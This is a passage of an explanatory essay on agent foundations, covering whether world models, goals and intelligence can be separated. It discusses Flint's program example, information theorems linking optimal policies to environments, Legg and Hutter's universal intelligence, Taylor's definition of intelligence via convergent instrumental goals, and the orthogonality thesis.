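Alex Flint raised a different difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's post. Flint starts with a program that first works out the most likely state of the world and then improves a plan in small steps. Flint then rewrites it so that at each step it tries out many possible world models, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and uses all of them to adjust the plan slightly. The new program should arrive at the same plan using more computation, but it never stores an overall view of the world. An observer with only its machine code might struggle to say which part is the model and which is the planner.

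This seems to show that good performance doesn't require a separate world model, but not that it doesn't require a separate goal, since the program still needs some standard for deciding which changes improve the plan. Flint suspected that he could entangle things further, and thought it would be very interesting if someone proved that the most efficient version of such a program must keep modelling and planning separate.

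He also gave examples of systems that affect distant things without planning. A virus makes people cough all over the world, and a computer with an automated attack on a common operating system could take over many others. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and programmers fix the flaw. An agent that could plan would look for another flaw. Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps finding new ways around obstacles. Jermyn thought it had a world model and a planning process only in a stretched sense, and suspected these might not be the right concepts.

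### What optimal behaviour reveals about the world

Some theorems do connect performance with information about the environment. Richens and colleagues needed an agent that can pursue many different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, assume only one, in the form of a reward that varies between states. An observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. If there are *n* states and *m* actions in each, the observer gains exactly

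*n* × log₂ *m* bits

of information about the environment. With three rooms and two actions in each, for instance, there are eight policies, and learning which is best gives 3 bits.

The proof shows that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. For any two policies and any environment, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they choose differently creates an environment in which the second policy has exactly the effects that the first had in the original. So for every environment in which the first policy is best, there is one in which the second is best. Ties are too rare to affect these shares. With eight policies, each is therefore optimal in an eighth of the environments, and learning which eighth contains the real environment provides 3 bits.

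This is a small part of what there is to know, since a complete description of the three rooms takes 12 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent represents the information. Their result applies equally to the worst possible policy, because that policy is optimal for the opposite reward. An observer has to know in advance that the policy is optimal and for which reward, so they can't use the theorem to discover either.

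An older theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd shows that a controller needs information about the initial state of its surroundings to reduce their entropy by more than it could without looking. Each extra bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and a controller can flip either switch. Without looking, it can't make the result any more predictable. If it sees one lamp, it can make sure that lamp ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty, and if it sees both, it can remove two. But a thermostat's switch also carries information about the temperature, so having the information needed for control doesn't show that a system plans or represents a goal.

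### Measuring intelligence without choosing a goal

Jessica Taylor, another agent foundations researcher, starts from intelligence instead of goals. By intelligence she means how good an agent is at achieving things, not just at knowing them. The best-known formal measure of this is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence. They score a policy π by the reward it can expect in every computable environment μ, and give simpler environments more weight:

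Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over environments μ,

where V is the expected total reward and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Testing across many environments means that an agent with a good strategy isn't penalised for bad luck in one of them.

Taylor objects that this measure fixes reward as the goal. A mesa-optimiser with a different goal might pursue it extremely effectively and still score badly. For example, if reward depended on making staples, a machine that filled the world with paperclips would score badly, but it would be absurd to conclude that it isn't smart.

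She notes that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both try to harness the energy of stars. So she proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. By this standard, the superconducting cables in Yudkowsky's example show how capable their alien builders are, even though nobody knows what the aliens want.

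Some readers questioned the definition of intelligence. One argued that convergent instrumental goals arise only when an agent acts repeatedly, but an agent can also be intelligent in a single move, such as answering a maths question. This reader thought that intelligent agents' pursuit of such goals may be a theorem, but shouldn't be the definition of intelligence. Taylor replied that the cases that matter most, such as inventing new technology, take many steps. She added that rating a system by the accuracy of its answers has the same fault as universal intelligence, because a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would count as stupid.

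Another reader pointed out that agents with equal abilities may control different things, and that their abilities overlap only when they can control a great deal. If so, Taylor's measure may suit very powerful agents better than weak ones such as mice. A third reader preferred to define intelligence by how wide a range of goals an agent could achieve. Taylor asked what "could" means for a paperclip maximiser, which will never try to reach a world without paperclips. She suggested it might make sense if the agent has a goal module and the rest of the agent could serve other goals, but this assumes Carlsmith's clean case.

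### What is left when intelligence is fixed

Taylor identifies goals by comparing agents that have the same design and are equally intelligent. If we can describe the remaining differences in their behaviour with something like a utility function, it is reasonable to call that their goal. She doesn't start by assuming that every agent has a final goal, because it is unclear what a mouse brain's final goals would be, for instance, and different designs might express goals in forms too different to compare.

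She illustrates this with an agent that stores only a value for each state it could be in, and always moves to the state with the highest expected value. The values must satisfy

V(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ *t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′), summed over next states *s*′,

where *t* gives the probabilities of the next states. In other words, a state is worth as much as the best that the agent can expect to reach from it. There is no reward and no discounting.

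In her example, the agent begins in a state called "start" and can move to "left" or "right", where it then stays for ever. The equation for "left" reduces to V(left) = V(left), so any number satisfies it, and the same is true of "right". But V(start) must equal the higher of V(left) and V(right).

| V(left) | V(right) | V(start) | Do the values satisfy the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes, and the agent goes right |
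| 8 | 5 | 8 | Yes, and the agent goes left |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | No |

The agent wants different things in the first and second rows. The third row shows a mistake rather than a different goal. Given an earlier choice between "start" and a permanent state worth 6, the agent would choose "start", expecting 7, but get 5. The agent's utility function therefore consists of the values of "left" and "right", though nothing in the agent labels them as goals. We find them by working out which values we can change freely and which must then change to match.

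Taylor acknowledges that this gets harder when states form cycles. The mouse can always get from any of the three rooms to any other, so the equation makes all the rooms equally valuable. We would have to add rewards or discounting to represent the mouse's preference for the kitchen.

The example also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that, for any physical system that responds to something in one way, another could respond in the opposite way. Taylor agrees that such systems are possible but argues that the change may make them less intelligent. Altering an agent so that it sometimes digs a ditch and fills it in again does more than change its goal, because the digging wastes resources the agent would need for almost any goal.

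### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. There are some obvious exceptions. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible won't acquire much energy, and a very impatient one won't invest for the future. Taylor expects Bostrom and Yudkowsky would accept such cases, but she is more interested in whether some goals make an agent unusually intelligent.

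She imagines agents that will always believe in Newton's physics and that want to arrange matter in particular ways. Some of them want an arrangement that happens to be a working quantum computer, though they don't know this and just find the structure pleasing. The computers may run more intelligent agents, which build more quantum computers. The Newtonian agents that like this structure therefore acquire computing power, which is useful for almost any goal, while equally careful Newtonian agents that like other structures do not.

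Taylor admits that the example is odd because it requires agents that never correct a false belief. In a less extreme version, the agents like varied and interesting arrangements of matter, which makes them more likely to discover quantum effects by accident. She also isn't sure that creating more advanced agents with goals of their own should count as an achievement of the agent that built them.

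The goals we attribute to an agent can depend heavily on our own picture of the world. A Newtonian observer watching an agent that understood quantum mechanics might conclude that it had a strange desire for certain arrangements of metal, when it only wanted computing power. There is also no neutral way to pick a typical goal, because what counts as random depends on how we describe the possibilities. For example, a randomly chosen square with sides of up to 2 metres has a one-half chance of having sides under 1 metre if all lengths are equally likely, but a one-quarter chance if all areas are equally likely.

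Taylor concludes that something can look like an adjustable goal without being independent of intelligence. There may be a design in which no goal has an advantage, but she thinks it would be hard to find. Her conclusion counts against assuming that we can change a real system's goal without affecting its intelligence, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is qualified by "more or less" and "in principle".

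Her Newtonian example, however, is persuasive largely because she defines intelligence as achieving convergent instrumental goals. On that definition, any agent whose final goal happens to be one of them will score well, even if it reasons no better than other agents. An agent whose goal was to destroy itself, and which found a very efficient way to do so, would have low intelligence on her definition but high optimisation power for its own goal. Carlsmith's Bob is better evidence that goals and abilities can be hard to separate, because he would be worse than Fred at the job on any reasonable definition of ability.
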